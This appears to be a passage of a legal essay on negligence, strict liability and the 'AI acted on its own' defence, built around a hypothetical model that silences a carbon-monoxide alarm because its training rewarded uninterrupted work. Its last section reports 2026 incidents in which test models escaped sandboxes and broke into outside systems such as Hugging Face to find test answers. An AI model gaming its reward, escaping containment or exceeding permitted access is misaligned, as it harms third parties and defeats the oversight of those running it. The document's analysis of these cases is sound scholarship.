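Sykes (2007), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence in Indiana Harbor*, thinks the outcome was sensible but the Restatement's factors make little economic sense. He would instead have dismissed the strict liability claim on the ground that the railway was itself in the business of moving such chemicals and had assumed the risk. An AI developer could not use that argument against the visitor, who was not in the AI business and had no contract with anyone in it.

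### Hiring someone else to do it

The mill owners in *Rylands* had used a contractor and still had to pay. The American rule, § 427A of the *Restatement (Second)*, holds someone who hires a contractor for work they know, or have reason to know, is abnormally dangerous liable for the resulting physical harm to the same extent as the contractor. With inherently dangerous work, the victim must at least prove that the contractor was careless. Under § 427A, a quarry owner and the blasting firm it hired could both be liable even if they took every precaution.

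Section 427A does not quite fit an AI delegate. Model A, which designed and trained Model B, cannot be liable for anything, so a developer liable only "to the same extent" as Model A would owe nothing. But a court should not need § 427A to hold the developer liable, because that section covers hirers who leave the activity to a separate business. A developer that supplies the goal, the computers and the money, and can stop the training at any time, is carrying on the activity itself, just as a quarry owner who sets off charges with an automatic timer is still carrying on the blasting. Section 519 would therefore apply to the developer directly.

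If AI training were abnormally dangerous, the developer would be just as liable after delegating it to Model A. This would be the strongest support existing law could give to the claim that developers cannot delegate safety duties to their systems.

### A fire among the frozen vegetables

Australia no longer has the rule in *Rylands*, but it kept much of the rule's protection against dangerous contractors. In *Burnie Port Authority v General Jones* (1994), General Jones stored frozen vegetables in coolrooms on the port authority's premises. The authority's contractor welded near cardboard cartons of Isolite, an insulating material that burns fiercely after sustained contact with a flame. The contractor didn't take proper precautions and started a fire, which spread to the coolrooms and damaged the vegetables.

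The Tasmanian appeal court held the authority liable under *Rylands*. The High Court of Australia upheld the result by five votes to two, but the majority ruled that negligence law had absorbed the old rule. Paterson explains the majority's reasons: nobody could say with confidence what a non-natural use was, and judges had added so many ideas from negligence, such as foreseeability, that *Rylands* would hardly ever give a remedy where negligence would not.

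The majority relied on two features of negligence law to protect neighbours. First, the care required increases with the danger, until it may amount "practically to a guarantee of safety". Second, an occupier who lets a contractor bring in a dangerous substance, or do something dangerous on the premises, owes a non-delegable duty to people outside. The authority was therefore liable for the welding even though it had not done the work itself.

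Justices Brennan and McHugh dissented. They would have kept *Rylands* as a separate tort, though they thought the authority was not liable under it, and they feared that the majority was reducing the protection the rule gave neighbours. Paterson sides with the majority. She points out that South Africa and Scotland get similar results from fault-based law by readily presuming fault when something dangerous escapes and by holding occupiers liable for their contractors.

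In *Biffa*, a later case about a similar fire, English judges excused the hirer because ordinary precautions would have made the welding safe. The Australian majority had thought the welding in its case was dangerous because it needed special precautions.

The scope of *Burnie* is uncertain. *Case Note* (2008) reports that the New South Wales Court of Appeal rejected any general doctrine of "extra-hazardous" activities and describes this as a departure from *Burnie*. A state court cannot overrule the High Court, so the duty presumably survives for people who control premises, but it may not cover every dangerous job.

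*Burnie* would help someone harmed by a model that escaped from a developer's data centre more than it would help the visitor, who was poisoned by a released product in a building the developer did not control. Either claimant would still have to show that someone was careless, which is harder if Model T did the work.

### Which activity, and who carries it on

American law classifies activities, not substances, as abnormally dangerous. Posner asked whether shipping acrylonitrile by rail through a city was abnormally dangerous, not whether the chemical itself was dangerous, which it plainly was. Similarly, the visitor's lawyers would have to name an activity rather than just argue that AI is dangerous, and their case would depend heavily on which activity they chose.

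"AI development" is too broad a category to count as an abnormally dangerous activity. It includes spam filters and chess programs, so a court would find that most of it creates no serious risk of physical harm. Training a frontier model is a better candidate, since only a handful of companies do it and the resulting model may be able to do great damage. However, the damage usually comes after training, when somebody uses the model.

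The narrowest option is to define the activity as letting an AI system train and approve another one without a person examining the work. This describes what went wrong with Model B better than the other two options, but Posner's reasoning counts against it. If a person reading Model T's list of tests would have noticed the missing alarm, reasonable care would have removed the risk and negligence law is enough. The visitor would have to show that delegated development stays highly dangerous even with sensible human checks. That would be hard to prove now, but it might become true if systems like Model A start using methods that no human expert can assess.

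The court would also have to decide who carries on the activity. Posner doubted the case against Cyanamid partly because it had only shipped the chemical, and railways had carried it. Ramakrishnan adds that courts have generally refused to hold sellers of dangerous things strictly liable for what buyers do with them. The commentary to § 20 gives the example of guns, where the danger lies in "their improper use" and not in the sale. On that view, the developer sold a model, and the property company carried on the activity that poisoned the visitor.

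The comparison with guns is weaker for models that the developer keeps on its own servers. Ramakrishnan explains that most frontier models are offered this way, with customers connecting through a website or other software, and that the developer can monitor use and cut off access. A gun maker has no part in what happens after the sale, but the developer's computers produce every instruction that Model B sends to the boiler. A court could reasonably see the developer as operating Model B together with the property company. If the developer had published the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) for anyone to download, it would look much more like a seller.

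When a company uses a model internally, there is no buyer. Ramakrishnan writes that the first known case of a misaligned model escaping from a frontier AI company and causing mischief outside has come to light. That is close to the facts of *Rylands*, with a model in place of the water. If any part of AI development is abnormally dangerous, the strongest candidate is training and running very capable models inside the company.

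### Risk, care and common usage

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, is the best-known advocate of applying this doctrine to AI. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he compares creating powerful systems that nobody understands to keeping a pet tiger. Under § 20, he would need to show that the activity is uncommon and that it creates a highly significant risk even when reasonable care is taken.

A risk can be highly significant even if the harm is improbable. Under the commentary to § 520, a slight chance of harm may be enough if the harm would be as great as that from a nuclear explosion. Weil relies on the possibility of catastrophe, including human extinction. He points out that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have signed a statement calling for the world to prioritize reducing the risk of extinction from AI. Those companies would therefore struggle to argue that the danger was unforeseeable.

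But the statement gives no probability of extinction, and Weil acknowledges that people disagree about the size or timing of the risk. Suppose one expert gives a training run a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people, and another puts it at 1 in 100 million. The first estimate implies 100 expected deaths, and the second implies 0.01. A judge would probably call the first risk highly significant but not the second. A court could settle such a disagreement about blasting by looking at its long record of accidents, but it could not do the same for frontier AI, which has never caused a catastrophe.

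A supporter of strict liability could reply that the experts' disagreement should matter less than it seems, because a developer pays only if harm occurs, so a company that thinks its model is safe should expect to pay very little. This is a good reason for a legislature to adopt strict liability while experts disagree, but it does not satisfy § 20, which requires a highly significant risk, not just a possible one.

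Weil's argument is strongest on the second requirement, that the risk remain despite reasonable care. He says aligning AI systems with human intentions is an unsolved technical problem, and quotes Anthropic's description of AI safety as a field where best practices are still "the subject of original scientific research". A developer could follow every established practice and still release something dangerous, so in this respect training a frontier model is more like early ballooning than maintaining a tank car.

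Weil also argues that the negligence inquiry is too narrow. If he runs someone over in his SUV, the court will ask whether he was speeding or texting, but not whether he needed such a large vehicle or should have made the trip. Similarly, he expects courts to examine how a developer tested its model, but not whether it should have trained the model at all. He may be right about what courts usually do, but in principle they can ask the larger question, because the commentary to § 520, as Henson quotes it, says that when an activity's value does not justify its risk, "it may be negligence merely to carry it on".

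Under Section 20, the danger must also remain when everyone takes reasonable care, including customers and other users. A terrorist who uses a model to make a weapon is not taking care, so the danger of deliberate misuse is a weak basis for calling the developer's activity abnormally dangerous. The danger that a model will pursue a harmful goal by itself is a much stronger basis, because it can remain even when everyone involved takes reasonable care.

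Weil thinks training a frontier model is clearly not a matter of common usage, because it takes so much computing power that few companies can do it. Moran's way of counting participants in *Indiana Harbor* supports him. However, the commentary to § 20 treats supplying electricity or gas as common usage even if one company serves the whole town, because nearly every building has a connection. A developer could make the same argument about a model that people use every day at home and at work. That argument is stronger for releasing a popular model than for training an experimental one used only inside the company.

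Ramakrishnan expects the requirement that an activity be uncommon to become harder to meet as more developers learn to build very capable models. In April 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, predicted that Chinese open-source models would match the hacking abilities of his company's newest model within a year and a half. If dangerous capabilities become common, § 20 could rule out strict liability just as more people are exposed to them, which seems perverse. Posner explains the requirement by reasoning that if an activity is extremely common, either people do not think it very dangerous or they know how to make it safer. But a technology that spreads in a few years may become common before either is true.

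In a passage he later reproduced to correct a critic, Weil writes that treating any software project as abnormally dangerous would be a "substantial doctrinal innovation". He says strict liability for advanced AI is "not the likely outcome of a mechanical application of existing doctrine", but he thinks it follows from the doctrine's purpose and that courts should adopt it if the evidence of extinction risk persuades them.

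### Examples that point to negligence

Two other advocates start from harms that have already happened. Henson applies the six factors to a widely used program that selects hospital patients for extra care. Researchers found in 2019 that the program passed over Black patients who were sicker than the white patients it chose, because it predicted patients' costs rather than how much care they needed. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and got the same result. Henson argues that even the program's creators had not understood the flaw, so the doctors who relied on it could not have removed the risk by being careful.

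But the manufacturer and the researchers changed what the program predicted and reduced the measured bias by 84%. Henson replies that fixing one bias may create others that nobody has noticed, which is possible. Even so, a court following Posner would apply negligence rather than strict liability, because better design and testing could remove most of this large risk.

Henson accepts that the six factors suit AI poorly and would drop the ones about common usage and place. She would not apply strict liability to every injury involving AI, and she would combine it with compulsory insurance modelled on the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which makes nuclear operators insure themselves and contribute to one another's losses up to a limit. Weil also wants strict liability but objects to the limit because he cares more about deterring catastrophes than compensating victims.

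Porcaro (2026) makes the argument with a more recent example in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* ("ultrahazardous" is the older word for abnormally dangerous). During testing, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and several other services. OpenAI took almost a week to discover that its own models had broken into Hugging Face. Porcaro argues that no guardrail on such a complex system can be perfect, so some risk to digital infrastructure will remain whatever developers do. Strict liability would also spare juries from deciding what reasonable care means in cutting-edge research.

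Porcaro calls the OpenAI incident a perfect example, but it has the same weakness as Henson's. By his own account, the company tested the model with few safeguards. That suggests a negligence claim and is little evidence of what would have happened if the company had been careful. A better example would be a breakout from a well-guarded system that the company was watching closely. Porcaro also concedes that courts have traditionally reserved the doctrine for physical harm. The only data known to have been lost was a set of answers to a hacking test. When he wrote in July 2026, he was still waiting for someone to try the argument in court.

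The visitor's injury is physical, but the rest of the strict liability claim would be weak for the same reason. The visitor could also plead negligence, but the best evidence for that claim, that one cheap test with an alarm would have exposed the problem, would weaken the strict liability claim by showing that reasonable care would have prevented the poisoning. Strict liability would be more useful if Model T had tested Model B with alarms and found no problem, but Model B had switched one off anyway for reasons nobody could discover.

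Posner's discussion of the petrol tanker suggests another argument for strict liability. An explosion can destroy the evidence of carelessness. An AI system that trains another may leave millions of lines of logs that nobody can interpret, and a claimant could argue that this makes negligence just as hard to prove. A court could address that problem without imposing strict liability by letting a jury infer negligence from the malfunction, as Ramakrishnan proposes.

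### Who should pay for misuse, and who gets the benefits

Ramakrishnan's main objections to strict liability are about policy, and one of them concerns misuse. Suppose a model teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to break into a cryptocurrency wallet and steal the contents. It seems wrong to make the developer pay for the theft just because the model taught well.

Customers can also change a model after they receive it. For example, a developer might give a university its newest model, which the university carelessly retrains to diagnose rare diseases, and a patient might then receive the wrong diagnosis. Ramakrishnan thinks the university may well be liable but doubts that any court would also hold the developer liable, unless the developer had reason to expect the university to be careless. A general-purpose model has so many possible uses and modifications that its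 developer can hardly foresee them all, which also makes the risks difficult to insure.

These examples count against making developers pay for everything their models help to cause, but much less against § 20. Teaching someone to program is not abnormally dangerous, and strict liability covers only the kind of harm that makes an activity abnormally dangerous. The patient's case also depends on the university's carelessness, whereas the § 20 test assumes that everyone takes reasonable care. Ramakrishnan recognises that advocates could propose a narrower rule, and has separate objections to it.

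The objection about benefits is more serious, because a developer collects only part of the value its model creates. If a medical chatbot helps thousands of patients, most of the benefit goes to them, but under strict liability the developer would pay for every plausible diagnosis that turned out to be wrong. It might then withdraw the service or train the model to say as little as possible about medicines, even though people would be better off with the information. Ramakrishnan thinks something like this has already happened with vaccines, whose makers probably left the market or cut production because of liability.

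The traditional reply comes from an English judge, who said in 1880 that if a dangerous machine cannot earn enough to pay for the damage it does, the public is better off without it. That works only if the machine's earnings reflect its full value to the public. Weil's better answer is that governments should subsidise the benefits separately and let developers pay for the harm. Ramakrishnan responds that a general subsidy would not change how a developer treats a particular request. However much public money the developer received, it would still lose by answering a risky question but not by refusing. Only a subsidy for particular kinds of answer would help, and probably no government could run one.

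This is a strong argument against strict liability for chatbots and other released models, but a weaker one against strict liability for a dangerous experiment inside the company. Internal research may also benefit the public eventually, but no patient is waiting for an answer, and the developer has much more control over what the model can reach.

Ramakrishnan considers a narrower rule that would apply strict liability only to abnormally dangerous capabilities, such as designing new pathogens. The objection is that courts would have no clear place to draw the line. An AI system that can attack a power grid by itself might qualify, but one that can find weaknesses in sophisticated software is a less obvious case, and one that can find them in simple software is less obvious still. These abilities differ mainly in how much harm they are likely to cause and how good a reason there is to release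 a model that has them, and courts already weigh both in negligence cases. Releasing a model with hacking abilities may even make people safer on balance if it helps defenders more than attackers.

Courts have drawn similarly uncertain lines before, for activities such as handling explosives and fuel, so vagueness alone is not a decisive objection. But under either version of the test, a judge would have to compare dangers that experts measure very differently, with few precedents to help. A legislature could avoid that difficulty by listing the capabilities that trigger strict liability, and it would not have to satisfy § 20. If the list included the design of pathogens, a developer that let Model A train a system for that purpose would be strictly liable for an outbreak the system caused. A developer whose model ran the heating in an apartment block would still be liable only if someone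 could prove negligence or find another basis for the claim.

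## Foreseeability and the defence that the AI acted on its own

The visitor poisoned by carbon monoxide will probably have to rely on negligence, which means proving both that the developer was careless and that this carelessness caused the poisoning. Between the carelessness and the poisoning, Model A designed and trained Model B, Model T approved it, and Model B itself decided to switch off the alarm. The developer will argue that its responsibility ended at one of these steps.

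### Burglars and falling trees

A court first looks for a factual cause by asking whether the harm would have happened even if the defendant had taken care. According to the California Legislature's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), the state's courts ask whether the carelessness was a "substantial factor" in the harm, which usually gives the same answer.

Every accident has many factual causes, so the law uses a second test, called proximate cause, to limit who is liable. Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, explains that American juries generally ask whether the injury was of the same general nature as the risk the defendant should have foreseen.

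Suppose a decorator goes to lunch and leaves a client's front door open, and a burglar walks in and takes the jewellery. The burglar acted freely and criminally, but the decorator is still liable, because the risk of burglary is what makes it careless to leave a door open. Now suppose that no burglar comes, but a neighbour phones the client, who drives home to shut the door and is injured when a tree falls on the car. The client would not have been on that road if the decorator had shut the door, so the carelessness is a factual cause of the injury. But the decorator is not liable, because the risk of a falling tree is not part of what makes it careless to leave a door open.

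The burglar and the tree both intervened between the carelessness and the harm, but only the tree is a superseding cause. The burglar falls under section 449 of the *Restatement (Second)*, which provides that if the chance that someone will do something is what makes the defendant careless, that act does not end the defendant's liability, even if it is a crime.

This rule greatly weakens the defence that the AI acted on its own. A developer tests a model before release largely because the model may do things nobody told it to do. If the developer carelessly skipped the test, it can't easily argue that Model B's unprompted decision broke the chain of causation, since the test was meant to catch such decisions. A developer also can't blame a mistake by Model A or Model T if it carelessly failed to supervise them.

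### The kind of harm and the path to it

A defendant can be liable for a kind of harm it should have foreseen even if nobody could have predicted how the harm would happen. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), which Abungu cites, workmen in Edinburgh left an open manhole unattended with paraffin lamps around it. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, causing an explosion that burned him badly. The boy won because burns from a paraffin lamp were foreseeable, even though the explosion was not.

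American courts have also found harm foreseeable when it came about in odd ways. In one case Abungu describes, a collision sent a railway engine careening around a circular track, and it injured a passenger in a second crash. In another, a taxi hit a building and loosened a stone, which fell and killed a bystander while people were removing the taxi.

Deciding how broadly to describe the kind of harm is difficult, and courts have no formula for it. The visitor's lawyers will say that a model controlling a building's heating injured someone in the building, which anyone could foresee. The developer will say that one AI system chose a reward, another overlooked its effect on alarms, and a third worked out that silencing an alarm would keep a boiler running. Abungu notes that a claim can still fail if the harm came through an unexpected chain of events.

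The visitor's best answer is that developers have long known about this kind of failure. *Artificial intelligence* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes how Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, was training a system to play a boat-racing game. The system learned to drive in circles, hit other boats and catch fire because this scored more points than winning the race. A model that silences an alarm because its training rewarded uninterrupted work fails in a similar way. A developer that knows about the boat-racing case can see that someone should check what Model A is rewarding, even without predicting that a model would silence an alarm.

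Foreseeability is harder for a claimant to show when another person's crime comes between the developer's conduct and the harm. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI has asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss a claim that ChatGPT encouraged a mass shooting at a university, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned. Model B had no criminal user, which makes the visitor's case easier.

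### Abungu's proposal

A judge may dismiss a case before it reaches a jury by ruling that the developer owed the claimant no duty of care. Abungu finds that states differ widely on how foreseeability affects that ruling. Courts in Arizona and Wisconsin leave foreseeability to the jury. Courts in New York look closely at the facts of each case, so a judge there could decide that nobody owed a duty to prevent such a peculiar error. Kentucky's courts gave up a similar approach largely because judges had been dismissing too many claims.

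Abungu would have judges treat all personal injuries resulting from the misuse, misalignment or malfunction of a developer's autonomous agent as a single category of foreseeable harm. The jury would still decide whether the developer took reasonable care and whether its carelessness caused the injury.

Abungu argues that developers should not benefit in court from an AI system's unpredictability, because it results from their own "abstraction choices". Developers pick large neural networks, which perform better, over simpler models that people can understand. They also give a model a goal to pursue instead of a rule for every situation.

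A developer could object that no simple model can do what a frontier model does, so its only real choice was whether to build one at all. This objection is fair for Model B but weaker for Models A and T, because the developer could have kept engineers in those jobs, or at least had engineers check the work. Abungu also cites research suggesting that when an agent creates other agents to do parts of a task, each brings its own risk of misalignment. A company that arranges its work this way should expect failures, even if it may not know which part will fail.

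The proposal would get the visitor's claim to a jury but do little to help it succeed. Abungu thinks the existing rules on proximate cause are fair to claimants and would leave them alone, saying that "the problem lies at the gate, not beyond it". But an unexpected chain of events is still a reason to reject a claim, and a developer with three AI systems between itself and the victim would rely on that defence.

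### From the reward to the boiler room

The table follows the chain on the assumption that the developer runs Model B on its own servers.

| Step | What the developer could foresee | Useful evidence | Who has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A designs the training | A model rewarded for avoiding interruptions may remove whatever interrupts it | The reward, Model A's plan, training logs | Developer |
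| Model T tests Model B | An automated tester may overlook a common hazard | The list of tests, the results, earlier trials of Model T | Developer |
| The developer releases Model B | Customers will connect it to equipment in buildings where people live | Marketing, approval records, staff messages | Developer |
| The property company installs it | Some customers will ignore instructions | Settings, messages with the developer, maintenance records | Mostly the property company |
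| Model B switches off the alarm | A silent alarm may leave people breathing carbon monoxide | Commands sent to the alarm, boiler records, medical records | Developer, property company and visitor |

The developer holds almost all the evidence about the first three steps. The visitor can demand it once a lawsuit is under way, but has to know what to ask for and ask before the developer deletes the logs or retires the model. The visitor's lawyers could question a human tester under oath about whether she had thought about alarms. They could ask Model T the same question, but its answer would be newly generated text and might have little to do with what happened during the tests.

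In one respect an AI system makes causation easier to prove. The visitor has to show that a proper test would more likely than not have exposed the problem, and if the developer kept a copy of Model B, experts can run the missing test. Suppose they put Model B in a simulated building and it switches off the alarm in 1% of runs. Ten runs would have had about a 10% chance of catching this, and 100 runs would have had a 63% chance, so the result may depend on how many runs reasonable care required. Simulated runs are usually cheap, so requiring 100 seems reasonable.

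An accident can have several factual causes. If either a better reward for Model A or a better test would have prevented the poisoning, both the flawed reward and the missing test caused it. Arguing that the reward was the true cause would therefore not help the developer.

If the developer kept no copy and few logs, a court might make it prove that its carelessness did not cause the harm. Abungu points out that American courts have sometimes done this when the defendant's own conduct deprived the claimant of evidence. In the California case *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), for example, a father and son drowned unseen in a motel pool. The motel had neither a lifeguard nor the warning sign that the law required in place of one. The court made the motel prove that the lack of a lifeguard had not caused the deaths, partly because a lifeguard would also have been a witness. An engineer who reviewed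 Model T's tests would likewise have been both a safeguard and a witness, but the comparison works only if the developer should have had such an engineer.

### Two more generations

Suppose Model B builds Model C instead of running boilers. Model C then builds Model D, which switches off the alarm. The developer's staff last looked closely at the work when they gave Model A its goal. The developer will say it could not have foreseen what a system three generations later would do.

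Distance does weaken some claims. If the visitor blames the reward that Model A designed, they have to show that its effect survived in Model D. Suppose each new model has a 70% chance of inheriting the flaw from the one before. Model C would then have the flaw 70% of the time and Model D 49%, so the visitor would narrowly fail to show that Model D more likely than not got the flaw from Model A. Some old authority also supports ending liability at a certain distance. In *Ryan v. New York Central* (1866), a railway carelessly set fire to its own woodshed, and New York's highest court refused compensation to the owner of a house that burned down when the fire spread. Many other states declined to follow that decision.

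But if the developer released Model D without a proper test, its own careless decision came only one step before the harm, and the visitor does not need to say anything about Models A, B or C. The three earlier generations would even count against the developer, because the less its staff understood about how Model D came to be, the more reason they had to test it.

The developer's responsibility weakens further when other people take over. If the developer published Model B's weights and a different company used them to build Models C and D, that company decided what to build, how to test it and whether to sell it. The first developer could still be liable if it should have expected the particular danger, for example because it knew, and told nobody, that Model B produced successors that disabled safety equipment. Without such a fact, a court would probably hold the second company liable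 instead.

*Scott v Shepherd* (1773), where Abungu finds an early form of this reasoning, supports looking at what happened at each step instead of counting the steps. A man threw a lit firework into a covered market. Two people in turn threw it away from themselves, and it exploded in Scott's face. The first thrower was liable because the other two had done what people do when a lit firework lands near them. Similarly, if a developer sets up a process in which each model builds the next and nobody intervenes, the later models are doing what the developer set them up to do.

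### Air Canada's chatbot

The best-known decision on the autonomy defence concerns an airline refund. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. According to the site's chatbot, passengers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying the ticket, but another page on the site contradicted this. Moffatt relied on the chatbot, paid the full fare and applied for a refund, which the airline refused.

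In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives – including a chatbot", but did not explain why. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers wrote that the airline was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He called this "a remarkable submission" and rejected it because the chatbot was just part of the airline's website.

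The words "separate legal entity" are therefore Rivers's description of the argument, and the airline may never have put it that way. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *Artificial intelligence* (2025), written for California's legislature, later presented the words as the airline's own. It reproduces a news report in which Air Canada "said" that its chatbot was a separate legal entity, and cites the case as an example of a defendant attempting the autonomy defence.

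Moffatt's claim was for negligent misrepresentation, so for Moffatt to win, Rivers had to do more than reject the argument. He also had to find that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. He made that finding without evidence about how the chatbot worked, because the airline had provided none. He also accepted Moffatt's figure for the bereavement fare, reasoning that the airline would have produced a different figure if it had one. A developer that withheld its test records might face a similar inference.

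The decision binds almost nobody. Law360 Canada's *Air Canada's Chatbot case* compares the tribunal to Ontario's small claims court. Moffatt had no lawyer, an employee represented the airline, and Rivers decided the matter on written submissions and awarded $812.02. An American court could consider the decision's reasoning but would not have to follow it. The case also concerned a company's statements to its own customer, which is very different from a physical injury to a stranger caused through a chain of models.

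### California's AB 316, clause by clause

California has gone further and banned the defence by statute. Assembly Bill 316 added § 1714.46 to the state's Civil Code, effective January 2026. In a letter to the governor, a sponsor of the bill at the University of San Diego (2025) compared the defence to a negligent dog owner blaming the dog.

FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* (2026) sets out the section's three subdivisions in full. Subdivision (a) defines artificial intelligence broadly, as a machine-based system with some autonomy that infers from its input how to produce outputs. The Assembly committee thought this definition covered everything from search engines to frontier models, so Models A, T and B all qualify.

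Subdivision (b) bars any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the claimant from arguing, as a defence, that the AI did the damage on its own. This covers both the developer and the property company. The ban applies to all civil actions, not just negligence claims.

Subdivision (c) still allows a defendant to raise any other affirmative defence, "including evidence relevant to causation or foreseeability". This wording is a little odd, because a defendant normally has to prove an affirmative defence, while the claimant has to prove causation. The drafters presumably meant only that defendants can still dispute causation. A defendant may also present evidence of the comparative fault of "any other person or entity". Under comparative fault, a jury divides responsibility into percentages.

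Those last words may affect how much the visitor can recover. In California, each defendant usually pays only its own percentage of the damages for pain and suffering. If a jury valued the visitor's suffering at $1 million and assigned half of the fault to Model A, the visitor would lose $500,000, because nobody can collect from Model A. The developer can ask the jury to assign a share of the fault to the property company, but it should not be able to do the same for Model A, which is neither a person nor, in the usual legal sense, an entity.

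The exceptions in subdivision (c) were a late addition to the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025). The version introduced in January lacked them and covered only those who "developed or used" AI. The April version added "modified". In June the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) printed a joint objection from TechNet, a technology industry group, and the California Chamber of Commerce. The two groups feared that courts would exclude any evidence about an AI system, even evidence relevant to causation, foreseeability or other people's fault. The committee replied that claimants would still have to prove every element of their case and that defendants could still answer them.

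On 2 September the Senate put that assurance into the bill by adding subdivision (c), which names the three subjects the opponents had listed. Plural Policy records no other amendment that month. According to BillSponsor's *California Assembly Bill 316*, the Senate then passed the bill 38 to 0, the Assembly agreed to the changes 78 to 0, and the governor signed it on 13 October.

Under the amendment, a defendant may not argue that the AI acted on its own but may argue that nobody could have foreseen what it did. These arguments are hard to separate, and the legislature's own analysis blurs the distinction. It predicts that defendants will argue that an AI system "acted unforeseeably, a contention this bill seeks to foreclose", but also says that the bill does not affect evidence of foreseeability. A claimant could quote the first statement, though a court would probably give more weight to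 the text of the statute, which protects that evidence. The developer could then show the jury the same logs as before, provided it used them to argue about what it should have expected and not about who made the decision.

No reported ruling appears to have applied the section by early December 2026. One is most likely to come from San Francisco, where a judge coordinated twelve lawsuits over ChatGPT in February, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) lists suits filed in 2025, before the section took effect, so the court may first have to decide whether the section applies to them. OpenAI may not need the banned defence, because subdivision (c) still allows it to dispute causation. In one of those cases, over the suicide of 16-year-old Adam Raine,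 the company says that his death "was not caused by ChatGPT", as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports.

### One case it changes and one it does not

The statute can change a result only if a court would otherwise have accepted the autonomy defence, and the legislature's analysts knew of no defendant who had used it successfully. But suppose the developer's staff read Model T's list of tests, notice that it contains no alarm, and release Model B anyway to meet a deadline. The jury finds this careless, and an expert shows that a single test would have exposed the problem. The developer's last argument is that Model B made its own decision, and that courts sometimes treat a person's free and deliberate act as a superseding cause. The rule about burglars weighs against this argument. A judge in another state might still accept it, but in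 California the statute bars it, so the visitor wins.

Suppose the developer had good evidence that Model T was reliable, and an engineer reviewed its tests. The tests included an alarm, which Model B left on in all 500 runs. After release, Model B switches an alarm off, and nobody can discover why. The developer can deny that it was careless, so it does not need to argue that Model B acted on its own. Section 1714.46 does not set how much care a developer must take, require a person to check Model T's work, or make the developer answer for Model T's mistakes when its reliance on Model T was reasonable. The Assembly committee wrote that the bill "does not alter the basis for liability". As before the statute, the visitor loses unless they can find other carelessness or another kind of claim.

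## Harms that existing claims may not reach

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the model-hosting platform Hugging Face during an internal OpenAI test, though nobody at the company had told them to. Like the visitor poisoned by carbon monoxide, Hugging Face had no part in the work that harmed it. But it would have a harder case to make, because nobody was physically hurt and the model mainly responsible was an internal prototype that OpenAI had never sold.

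### The July 2026 intrusions

OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. OpenAI (2026) explained on 21 July that it had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking to see the models' full abilities. The models were supposed to have no open internet access, but they got out through a previously unknown flaw and broke into Hugging Face to find the answers to the test. Hugging Face had announced the intrusion on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing whose AI was responsible.

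OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August, gave a fuller and much more damaging account. In late May, an internal team had seen an agent reach the internet without permission. In early July, the agents' activity crashed a shared service, but the staff who responded did not understand the wider problem, and the tests resumed after repairs. OpenAI had software that checks models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but had not run it on these tests. The company thinks the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* adds that a June alert had not stopped the evaluation, and that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment.

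OpenAI's first disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that supplied the test environments. In the most serious case, Claude reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data. Anthropic wrote that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", but this promise about repairs is not an admission of legal liability.

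Anthropic at first called these incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude seemed to believe that the real systems were part of the exercise. In a later assessment, Anthropic disclosed a fourth intrusion, from January 2026, and conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed. It found that the models had tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real and had been reckless in pursuing their task. This change could matter in court. Anthropic could try to put much of the blame on Irregular if a wrong network setting was the whole problem, but if the models were also reckless, a claimant could question how Anthropic trained them and why its own checks had not warned it.

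### Whether Hugging Face has a claim

The most obvious claim is under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking law, which allows victims to sue for their losses. *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* (Voss, 2026) reports that Hugging Face had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and hire outside investigators. The difficulty with such a claim is the Act's intent requirement.

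In *AI Gone Rogue*, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) argue that the developer could still be liable. They point to a provision covering anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and "recklessly causes damage" as a result. In their view, it could be reckless to disable a capable model's safeguards and give it even a restricted link to the outside world. They cite the conviction of Robert Morris, whose self-replicating program spread across university, government and military computers without further direction from him. They also cite a court's decision to allow a claim against Porsche over a remote software update that caused unintended damage.

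Voss, a software developer and not a lawyer, identifies the weakness in this argument. The provision requires only recklessness about the damage, but the access itself must be intentional. Morris released his program onto a network and Porsche sent its update to the car, while OpenAI was trying to keep its models off the internet. Lawyers writing on Mondaq also object that nobody at OpenAI intended to hack Hugging Face. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) explains that the basic offence under Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 also requires intent, so it may not cover companies that release a dangerous system carelessly or recklessly.

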